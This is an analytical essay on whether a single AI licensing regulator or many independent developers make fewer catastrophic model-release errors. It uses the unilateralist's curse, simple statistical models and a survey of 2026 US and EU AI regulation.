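# One AI licensing regulator or many developers: which makes fewer catastrophic release errors

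## The release decision, its two errors and the two arrangements compared

An AI licensing regulator is a public authority that must approve a model before its developer may release it. Without such an authority, each developer makes the decision alone. Much of the debate over licensing concerns cost, enforcement and political control, but part of it is statistical, because one decision-maker and many independent ones make mistakes at different rates even if all of them are equally skilled and well-meaning.

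Suppose that ten developers have each trained a model that would speed up vaccine research but also help a small group build a biological weapon. Each developer wants to release its model only if release would do more good than harm. None of them can observe that balance directly, so each estimates it, and their estimates differ. Nine developers judge the risk too high and withhold their models, but the tenth is more optimistic and releases its model. The capability is then available despite the other nine developers' caution. Now suppose that the law gives the decision to one public authority. Its estimate may also be wrong, but a more optimistic developer cannot override it.

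Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem of the ten developers the unilateralist's curse. Their examples include geoengineering and a magazine's publication of how the hydrogen bomb works. They consider a deliberately crude remedy in which only the tallest of the people able to act may decide. This rule removes the group's bias towards action as long as the individuals have no bias of their own, but it gives no protection if the tallest person judges badly. A licensing regulator is in effect the same arrangement, with staff and legal authority added. A simple model can show how badly the regulator can judge before ten independent developers would do better.

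### Two errors of unequal weight

Release can mean publishing a standalone model, offering it as a service or building it into an application. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts all of these as deployment decisions, and attributes their difficulty to uncertain downstream effects and the variety of ways in which a developer can release. The model below simplifies this variety to a yes-or-no decision.

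This decision can go wrong in two ways. The first, a catastrophic release error, is releasing a model whose true net value is negative because of severe, irreversible harm. The second, a wrongly blocked release, is withholding a model whose true net value is positive.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing AI, recounts a drug case that helps explain why the first error weighs more. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat without testing it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, and more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last 234 gallons. The recall ended the poisonings. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the file of numbers that determines the model's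 behaviour, because anyone with a copy can run it. *Certified Safe* treats possessing the weights as equivalent to having trained the model. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still switch the service off, but this does nothing about a pathogen that a user has already made.

If an authority wrongly blocks a release, it can usually correct the error later, because the developer can test further and apply again. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) builds an economic theory of regulation on the contrast between learning about a technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, and learning by waiting, which delays the gains. As a rough illustration, wrongly holding back a useful model for one year of a ten-year working life destroys about a tenth of its value, while releasing a catastrophic model causes all of its harm.

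The two errors are unequal only in degree, because patients who die while a useful model is withheld have also suffered irreversible harm. Counting only catastrophic release errors would also absurdly favor an authority that refuses every application, since it would never commit one. Any fair comparison needs to count each error separately.

### The model and its notation

Bostrom and colleagues describe N agents who each perceive the true value of an action plus a random error. The same set-up, with a regulator added, can describe AI releases. A dangerous model has a true net value of −h, where h is a positive number called the harm level. Developer i perceives −h plus its own error and releases the model if the sum is above zero, which means its error exceeds h. The regulator perceives −h plus a bias, b, plus its own error, and it approves the model if b plus its error exceeds h.

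The bias b is the average amount by which a decider overrates the value of release, so a positive b means leniency and a negative b means strictness. Random error varies around that average from one judgment to the next, and its typical size is the standard deviation. One developer's standard deviation serves as the unit, so it equals 1. The regulator's standard deviation is called s, or noise. The regulator's judgments scatter half as much as a developer's when s = 0.5 and twice as much when s = 2.

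The errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which small errors are common, large ones are rare, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates. About 68 per cent of errors lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two. The symbol Φ (the Greek capital phi) stands for a running total under this curve. Φ(x) is the share of errors that fall below x standard deviations, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.841 and Φ(2) about 0.977. The share above x is whatever remains, 1 − Φ(x). Two formulas follow:

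- the chance that one unbiased developer releases a harmful model is 1 − Φ(h);
- the chance that the regulator approves it is 1 − Φ((h − b)/s).

| Harm level h | Chance that one developer wrongly releases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

At h = 1, an unbiased regulator with s = 1 has the same 15.9 per cent chance of error as a single developer. Leniency of b = 0.5 raises this to 30.9 per cent, as does doubling the noise to s = 2 with no bias, because either change lowers the threshold to half a standard deviation of the regulator's error. Strictness of b = −0.5, with s back at 1, lowers the chance to 6.7 per cent. These figures illustrate how the model behaves and do not estimate how likely any real AI system is to cause a disaster.

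The harm level, h, is in practice closer to a measure of how visible a harm is than of how great it is, because it measures judged net value relative to the scatter of developers' judgments rather than in dollars or deaths. An enormous harm can have a small h if experts disagree wildly about that kind of model, since ordinary errors of judgment are then large enough to hide it. When the evidence is clear, a much smaller harm can have a large h, and hardly anyone will miss it.

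The baseline favors the developers by assuming they are unbiased. *Certified Safe* gives reasons to doubt this: competition rewards firms that skimp on safety, and developers collect most of the gains from a release while the public bears the risks. The baseline also assumes that all errors are independent. Developers that rely on the same published tests would tend to make the same errors, so ten developers would provide fewer than ten independent judgments.

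### One shared action or many separate models

"Ten developers" can describe two quite different situations, and the case for a single judge is much stronger in one than in the other.

In the first, all ten can take effectively the same action. Bostrom and colleagues require that the action's value not depend on who takes it. For AI, this roughly holds when several developers have models with the same dangerous capability and any one of them could publish it. The first release does the damage, and a second adds little. All ten people are therefore judging the same true value, −h.

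In the second situation, the developers have ten different models, each with its own true value. Each developer can release only its own model, so if a cautious developer withholds its model, nobody else can release it. Each model gets one judgment, from the regulator if there is one and from its developer if not.

This comparison assumes h = 1 throughout and an unbiased regulator exactly as accurate as a developer. With ten separate models, each has a 15.9 per cent chance of a wrong release under either arrangement, so there are 1.6 wrong releases on average. The chance that all ten judgments are right is 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 17.8 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophic release error is 82.2 per cent. Moving the decisions to the regulator changes neither the average number of errors nor the chance of at least one, provided that it judges each model afresh.

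With one shared action, ten developers again produce an error 82.2 per cent of the time, because the most favourable of their estimates determines the outcome for everyone. A regulator that rules once produces it 15.9 per cent of the time. The regulator's whole advantage comes from replacing ten judgments of the same question with one, since its judgment is no better than before.

Anyone who argues for licensing from the number of AI companies therefore has to show that those companies face the same decision. If their models differ in what they can do, a regulator reduces the average number of errors only if it judges better or more strictly than the developers. Most real cases probably fall in between. Two companies' models may share a dangerous capability but have different safeguards, so people can learn much, but not everything, about the danger of one from the release of the other.

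### The licence as a gate

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm may not legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft this way, and the FDA approves new drugs this way. In both cases, the firm supplies the evidence. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme for AI in which a developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could deploy only after the regulator had checked the results.

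*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a gate could stand: before training, before the publication of weights, and before access through an interface that the developer controls. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, and argues that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate, because a model can be stolen or leaked before anyone applies to deploy it. The same paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. The comparison between one regulator and many developers concerns the last gate before release, and assumes that nothing bypasses it.

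A licence permits release but does not require it, so a model is released only if a developer applies and the regulator approves. A catastrophic release error therefore requires both to make a mistake. In the shared case with h = 1, at least one of ten developers who still judge for themselves applies 82.2 per cent of the time, and an unbiased regulator with s = 1 approves 15.9 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a harmful model passes both stages in 13.0 per cent of cases. If the regulator approved everything, the figure would return to 82.2 per cent. So as long as developers judge as carefully as before, licensing cannot add catastrophic release errors, but it can wrongly block releases.

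That protection disappears if developers stop judging safety for themselves. A company that faces a regulator may decide that safety is now the regulator's job and apply whenever a licence would be profitable. If at least one company always applies, the chance that a harmful model is released equals the regulator's chance of error, and a sufficiently noisy or lenient regulator can do worse than ten conscientious developers acting alone. This assumption is less favourable to the regulator, which makes it the sensible one for finding the point at which the regulator loses its advantage. Any self-restraint that remains among applicants would lower the risk further.

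### How far such a regulator exists in December 2026

No American statute requires a regulator's approval to release an AI model. The main federal instrument, *Executive Order 14409* of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a step that precedes public release. The National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in the section providing for this framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

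Critics say that a licensing system has developed anyway. Adam Conner, writing for the progressive Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July, the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in October. The episode is good evidence that the government has leverage but weaker evidence of a licence, since OpenAI was responding to a request. Outsiders also cannot estimate the reviewers' noise or bias while the standard remains secret.

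The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to a gate. As MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the bill, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before first release and again after substantial modification. The evaluation would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers could generally deploy only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could deploy, which in the terms of the model is an approval without a judgment. Drug law once set a similarly short deadline. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 statute gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

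The bill went to two House committees, and there is no sign that it has moved since. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules. It was in committee in both chambers when The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on it. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework she has yet to introduce as a bill.

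Other proposals would give the government power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which is in the House Homeland Security Committee according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. Under these three proposals a developer can release a model unless someone intervenes, whereas a licensing system holds it back until the authority approves it. The difference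 is large when the harm can't be undone.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. The states have moved faster, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which falls well short of requiring approval before release.

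Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has held this power since August 2026 and can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider still needs no prior approval to put such a model on the EU market.

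## How the most optimistic of many developers comes to decide

The 82.2 per cent chance that at least one of ten developers wrongly releases a shared capability at h = 1 is one case of a general formula. A single developer judges a harmful model correctly with probability Φ(h). If the errors of N developers are independent, all of them judge correctly with probability Φ(h)^N. The chance that at least one releases is whatever remains:

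1 − Φ(h)^N

| Developers (N) | Chance of release at h = 1 | At h = 2 | At h = 3 | Average of the highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.67% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.34% | 1.54 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% | 2.51 |

Adding developers multiplies the chance of error most when a single developer would almost never make one. Ten developers make the error about ten times as often as one does at h = 3, but only about five times as often at h = 1, because their combined chance of making it is already close to 100%.

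The last column explains the pattern. Each developer's error averages zero, but the highest of ten errors averages 1.54. If the true value is −1, the most favourable of ten estimates therefore averages +0.54, and the developer that holds it judges the model moderately beneficial, though it may have been as careful as the others. The average highest error rises slowly with the number of developers, so going from ten to 100 adds less than one standard deviation. A single developer is more likely to withhold a model than to release it if the model is harmful at all. For a group to be more likely to withhold it, h must exceed about 1.0 with four developers, about 1.5 with ten and about 2.5 with 100.

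Bostrom and colleagues, who derived the formula, write that the chance of a wrongful action at h = 1 passes 50 per cent with just four agents. The formula gives 49.9 per cent for four, so it takes five, but the difference doesn't affect their argument. In one of their historical cases, far more than five people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two to hunt. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

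### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

The same statistical effect appears in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an object whose value none of them knows exactly. If their estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the company that made it wins and overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it worsens as the number of bidders grows. Bostrom and colleagues see their own problem as having the same structure, except that a bidder wants a purchase worth the price and the unilateralist wants to serve the common good. A bidder that overpays also loses its own money, so it has a reason to bid lower next time. But when a developer wrongly releases a dangerous model, most of the loss falls on other people, and if the loss is severe enough, there is no later decision in which to apply the lesson.

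Large groups also have a reputation for good judgment, which rests on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. Errors cancel when many estimates are averaged, but the highest estimate tends to move further from the truth as more estimates are added.

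When five equally skilled developers assess a model with h = 1, the chance of a catastrophic release error depends heavily on how their judgments are combined. If any one of them may release the model, the chance is 57.8 per cent. It falls to 3.1 per cent if a majority must agree, and to 1.3 per cent if they act on the average of their estimates. A single regulator as accurate as one developer has a 15.9 per cent chance of error, which is far lower than when any developer may release, but it doesn't use the information in the other four judgments.

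### Harms that everyone can see

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most areas. According to the essay, the danger is already widely understood in areas that need special caution, such as sharing weapons technology, so well-meaning individuals who act alone are at most a minor part of the problem there.

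The table partly supports this. A harm that people widely understand has a high h, and at h = 3 the chance that at least one of ten developers releases the model is only 1.34 per cent. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one judgment in a hundred is careless and has five times the usual scatter. The chance of release then triples to 4.0 per cent. So the curse can apply even to obvious dangers if anyone able to release the model is prone to large errors.

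It is also doubtful that experts understand the worst harms of AI in this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technological change. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The median was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0 to 70 per cent. These estimates concern AI as a whole, not any particular model, but people who disagree this much about the general danger are unlikely to agree closely about a borderline release.

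Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters everywhere, because many institutions already limit it. His example is a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening and sees a warning of possible side effects. The chemist should pass the molecule on anyway, since the later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers, and so an optimist at an early stage does little damage. A release licence would add a comparable later check for AI developers.

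Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme harms, in areas with little regulation, and with new technologies. In 2016 he named future AI as a case that combines all three. Rare harms provide little data, so people's conclusions depend on the theoretical models they prefer. These models differ greatly, which lowers h. He also describes how researchers defended experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous. They relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities, procedures that science had developed for ordinary research problems.

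### When developers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who share priorities are likely to share errors as well, and so far the calculation has assumed that developers share none. In reality they read the same papers and hire from the same small field. A simple way to include this is to divide each developer's error into a common part, C, and a part of its own, e:

error of developer i = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

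C and each eᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two developers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. For a given value of C, all N developers judge correctly with probability Φ((h − √ρ · C)/√(1 − ρ))^N. Averaging this over the possible values of C gives the chance that nobody releases.

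With ten developers and h = 2, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that at least one releases from 20.6 per cent to about 13.3 per cent, roughly the same as for six independent developers. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 5.9 per cent, equivalent to fewer than three independent developers, and complete correlation lowers it to 2.3 per cent, the same as for a single developer. The reduction is larger for harms that are harder to see. At h = 1, a correlation of 0.5 makes ten developers equivalent to between four and five independent ones.

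When developers share errors, their number is a weaker argument for a regulator, because the regulator replaces fewer separate judgments. At h = 2, ten independent developers make the catastrophic error nine times as often as one judge of the same skill, but at a correlation of 0.5 they make it about six times as often. The rate falls because the developers are more likely to be right or wrong together, though each is still as likely to err as before. When one releases a dangerous model, several others have probably misjudged it too.

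Developers seem to share some blind spots. Companies publish documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that the available methods for anticipating misuse are immature. When most developers never look for a danger, the resulting error belongs to the common part, C, and adding another developer with the same habits does little to expose it.

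AI systems that help to assess risk could be another shared source of error. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the survey mentioned above, also reports language models' answers to its question about existential risk. Their answers averaged 10.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 points among the human researchers, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. If developers use such models for part of their risk assessment, the developers' conclusions may converge in the same way. The models' answers also agreed about causes, with 88 per cent giving loss of control over AI as the main one and almost none giving malicious use. A release decision often depends on the risk of malicious use, so this shared omission would matter if it also occurred when models grade safety tests.

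That condition may not hold. The survey measured agreement on only one broad question, and models can agree closely and still be wrong. Their estimates also rose with price, from 7.0 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 per cent for a typical expensive one, so two developers that used graders of different quality might reach different views. The evidence makes a correlation above zero very plausible, but it does not show whether 0.5 is too high or too low.

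### Raising the bar for release

Developers could reduce the effect without a regulator if each took it into account. A developer's decision matters only when all the others withhold, because otherwise the capability comes out anyway. Each developer should therefore estimate the value of release on the assumption that all the others have considered it and decided against it.

Suppose four developers each run one independent assessment that is right three times in four, and the model is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful before anyone assesses it. One developer gets a favourable result, which on its own implies a 75 per cent chance that release would do good. But if the other three would each release on a favourable result, this developer's choice matters only when all three have had unfavourable ones. With one favourable result and three unfavourable, the chance that release would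 do good is 10 per cent. The developer should therefore withhold the model, even without having spoken to the others.

Auction theorists call the corresponding adjustment bid shading, in which a rational bidder offers what the object would be worth if its own bid were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent for unilateral action. They assume that the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each agent's error has the same spread. Every agent acts only if its estimate exceeds a common threshold, T. At the best T, an agent whose estimate is exactly T expects a value of zero, assuming all other estimates are lower. A lone agent should use a threshold of zero. The best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten.

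With four developers and h = 1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a catastrophic release error from 49.9 per cent to 8.8 per cent. With ten developers, raising it from zero to 1.5 cuts the chance from 82.2 per cent to about 6 per cent. Both results are below the 15.9 per cent for an unbiased regulator as accurate as a single developer. However, a higher threshold also blocks more of the useful models, and a regulator could raise its own threshold too.

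One objection is that if the curse disappears when agents reason properly, it is a problem of irrational agents, and the number of developers is no reason to take the decision away from them. The objection has force, but rational agents do not escape the curse entirely, because neither always withholding nor releasing on a favourable assessment is a stable rule. In the example with four developers, each concluded that it should withhold whatever its own assessment showed. But if all of them do this, their withholding reveals nothing about their assessments, so a developer with a favourable result should trust it and release. If all of them release on favourable results, the argument for withholding applies again.

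In one stable solution, every developer treats the others alike and releases at random on only some of its favourable results. With 15 developers, assessments that are right three times in four, and equal weight on the two kinds of error, each should release on about 15 per cent of its favourable results. A harmful model then comes out about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent when every developer trusts its own assessment and 25 per cent for a single judge with the same assessment. The higher thresholds did better because the estimates they applied to come in degrees, so a developer can wait for unusually strong evidence. When an assessment yields only a pass or a fail, all favourable results look the same, so a developer can be more cautious only by ignoring some of them at random.

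Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make the correction. To make it, an agent has to know or estimate how many others could act, how their errors vary and whether those others are using the same strategy. Human beings only approximate the ideal reasoner, and they can rarely put a single number on the value of a real decision. The correction also works poorly unless everyone makes it. If nine of ten developers adopt the threshold of 1.5 and the tenth keeps a threshold of zero, the chance of a catastrophic release error at h = 1 rises from about 6 per cent to about 20 per cent.

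Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by talking to one another. If they pooled their evidence and then acted on the average estimate, they would do better than any of them alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous, for example if one company had to explain to nine others exactly how its model helps with a weapon. They add that people often still disagree when they have all seen the same facts.

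### Whether people make the correction

Experiments with auctions and similar games suggest that people often fail to reason about what it means for their own choice to be decisive. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment in which Holt and Sherman asked participants to bid for a company. The seller knew what the company was worth and accepted only bids that covered it, and any company would be worth 50% more under the buyer. A bid therefore succeeds only when the company is worth no more than the bid, so the companies a buyer gets are worse than average. In one version, the best bid was 3.00 and a buyer who ignored this selection would bid 3.56, but the actual bids were even higher.

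Another version of the same game suggests that a failure of reasoning explains that result better than greed, excitement or a general taste for risk. The best bid in that version was 1.00, and a buyer who ignored the selection would bid only 0.81. Participants bid even less than that. The same oversight pushed bids up in one version and down in the other.

Professional training may not prevent the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two evaluated their recommended policies with a method that is prone to the winner's curse and so tends to overstate the policies' benefits. However, economists who studied firms' bids in US federal auctions have found that the firms adjust for the curse much as the theory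 recommends. Those firms bid repeatedly and find out what their purchases were worth. A developer deciding whether to release a model with a possible catastrophic use doesn't get that practice.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested unilateral decisions directly. They begin with a research team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome when other researchers might have held back over biosecurity concerns. Their eight main experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Others were games that members of the public played for money. In every case, everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

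Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility made this less common when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

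One of the games shows how little players can adjust to group size. Baldava describes its rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment. One of two boxes holds a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each player receives a private hint that is right with a stated probability between 51 and 100 per cent, and sets in advance a threshold for how strong a hint for box B must be before insisting on it. The best threshold follows from the rules, and Baldava estimated the thresholds that people actually used by fitting a simple formula to the data of Lewis and colleagues.

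| Players able to insist | Best common threshold | Typical threshold, one-cent prize (Baldava's fit) | Typical threshold, one-dollar prize (Baldava's fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 80% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 81% |

The fitted thresholds are approximations, not figures published by Lewis and colleagues, but they match the general findings. In groups of three, people were about right when playing for a cent and somewhat too cautious when playing for a dollar. People hardly changed their behaviour in larger groups, although the best threshold rose steeply with group size. When box A holds the prize, somebody in a group of ten wrongly insists on box B in about 45 per cent of rounds if all ten use a threshold of 76 per cent, and in about 12 per cent if they all use the best threshold.

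The experiments are mixed evidence about AI. There are few frontier companies and their leaders know that the stakes are high, and fear of responsibility helped most under those conditions. But losing a dollar is far less serious than causing a catastrophe, and the participants decided as individuals. A company spreads a release decision over many employees, so each of them may feel less responsible than a lone player does. The box game also had explicit rules about who could override whom, which developers have to work out for themselves. Developers who do not know how many rivals have the same capability cannot calculate the right threshold.

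### How many developers count

For a given danger, N is the number of organisations that could make the capability available. This is usually smaller than the number of AI companies and much smaller than the number of models. The survey of language models covered at least 241 models, but they do not represent 241 independent judgments, because several can come from one company with one leadership and one release policy.

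Counting only the organisations known to have a capability can also underestimate N. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, four governments were believed to know how it worked, and all four had decided to keep the secret, so N appeared to be four. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. The true N included anyone who could reconstruct the secret from outside. For an AI model, N includes followers who can train something similar, as well as employees or thieves who could leak the weights.

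Followers matter because a capability stays withheld only if each developer that later acquires it also decides not to release it. Suppose one developer reaches a dangerous capability alone and another independent developer catches up every three months. At h = 1, the chance that somebody has released it is 15.9 per cent at the start, 29.2 per cent after three months, 40.4 per cent after six, 49.9 per cent after nine and 57.8 per cent after a year. A lead of a few months therefore only delays the selection effect. The delay is useful if people prepare during it, for example by repairing software that a model could attack, because an eventual release then does less harm. The relevant N is the number of developers that acquire the capability before such preparations have removed most of its danger.

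When developers decide in sequence rather than simultaneously, later ones can also learn from earlier decisions. A developer that knows four others had the same capability and withheld it has strong evidence against release. But it can know this only if they disclose what they had, and a developer worried about imitation may prefer to say nothing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this choice in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium atoms released enough neutrons for a possible chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he assumed, correctly, that others were close to the same discovery, and decided to tell no one. They think it plausible that others silently did the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind and started the British atomic bomb project, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer that withholds a model today can likewise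 reconsider whenever circumstances change, and it could make an error each time it does.

Developers also differ in how well they judge, so the number of developers alone can be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose that nine developers are careful, with half the usual random error, and a tenth has twice the usual error. At h = 1, the chance that at least one of the nine releases is 18.7 per cent, while the chance that the tenth releases is 30.9 per cent. Removing several of the careful developers would reduce the risk less than improving the tenth developer's judgment.

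The developers who can release a system are also not a random sample of the people who might have judged whether to release it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people cannot take an action because they earlier decided it was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. Some of the most pessimistic judges of advanced AI may have left the field for this reason, or never entered it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds overconfidence and the winner's curse prevalent in the AI industry because it is young and contains many start-ups that depend on venture capital. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but the mechanism is plausible anyway, because people who expect a technology to go well are more likely to found companies that build it. Their estimates would then be too favourable on average even without commercial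 pressure, and the formula, which assumes no such bias, would understate the risk.

Differences between companies' release decisions are evidence of selection on the maximum only if the models have similar dangerous capabilities after safeguards, the terms of access are similar, and the companies decided freely. Suppose one company restricts a model to selected partners while another sells a model of similar capability to everyone. The more permissive decision determines what the public can do, but the two companies may agree about the danger. The second may have stronger safeguards, or its model may refuse the requests that worry the first. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 doesn't qualify as evidence, because the company acted at the government's request.

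## How much random error one regulator can have before it does worse

A regulator that rules once on a shared danger avoids the problem of the most optimistic of many judgments deciding the release, but its one judgment may be less accurate than any developer's. With no bias, its chance of a catastrophic release error, 1 − Φ((h − b)/s), simplifies to 1 − Φ(h/s). This chance rises with the noise, s, but never reaches 50 per cent, because an unbiased regulator underrates a model as often as it overrates it, however noisy its judgment.

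Break-even noise is the value of s at which the regulator errs exactly as often as N independent developers. Setting 1 − Φ(h/s) equal to 1 − Φ(h)^N and solving for s gives:

s = h / Φ⁻¹(Φ(h)^N)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a share of errors into a number of standard deviations. At h = 2, all ten developers judge correctly 79.4 per cent of the time. On the bell curve, 79.4 per cent of errors fall below 0.82 standard deviations, so break-even noise is 2 divided by 0.82, or about 2.43. A regulator whose judgments scatter 2.4 times as widely as a developer's would do as well as ten developers acting separately.

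| Harm level h | Break-even noise, 5 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none: regulator always wins | none: regulator always wins | none: regulator always wins |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.43 | none: regulator always wins |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.46 |

When h is below about 1.5, the regulator makes fewer catastrophic release errors than ten developers, however large its random error. This is because the developers would then release the harmful model more than half the time, while a regulator that decided by coin toss would release it half the time.

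The margin shrinks as the harm grows because ten developers have ten chances to make a large error, while a noisy regulator has one chance but a wider spread of errors. The number of chances matters more at moderate harm levels. The spread matters more at high levels, where large errors are so rare that a slightly wider spread makes them many times more common. At h = 4, a regulator with s = 1.17 needs an error of 3.42 of its own standard deviations to approve the model, and such errors are ten times as common as errors of 4 standard deviations. If s is 2, the regulator approves the model 2.3 per cent of the time at h = 4, about 72 times as often as ten developers would release it. At h = 2, however, the same regulator does better, with a 15.9 per cent chance of error against the developers' 20.6 per cent.

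A real regulator would face a mixture of harm levels. If all levels were equally common, it would make fewer catastrophic release errors in total than ten developers as long as s stayed below about 3.9. Most errors happen at low harm levels, where ten developers do badly. Weighting each error by h lowers that limit to about 2.3, but h reflects how visible a harm is, so this weighting is only a rough guide to the damage. If the gravest harms were mostly at h = 3 or above, the regulator would have to be nearly as precise as a single developer to do better than the ten.

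### When large errors are more common

The shrinking margin depends on errors following a bell curve, and experts' errors about new technologies may not. Suppose instead that large errors follow a power law, where the chance of an error greater than x is proportional to x^−α. With α = 3, doubling x cuts that chance to one-eighth.

For a very large h, the chance that at least one of N developers makes such an error is close to N times the chance for one developer. Widening the regulator's spread by a factor of s multiplies its chance of such an error by s^α. The regulator and the group of developers are equally likely to make one when s^α = N, so break-even noise approaches N^(1/α), which is about 2.15 for ten developers and α = 3. It doesn't shrink towards 1, because widening the spread by a given factor multiplies the chance of a large error by the same amount however large the error is.

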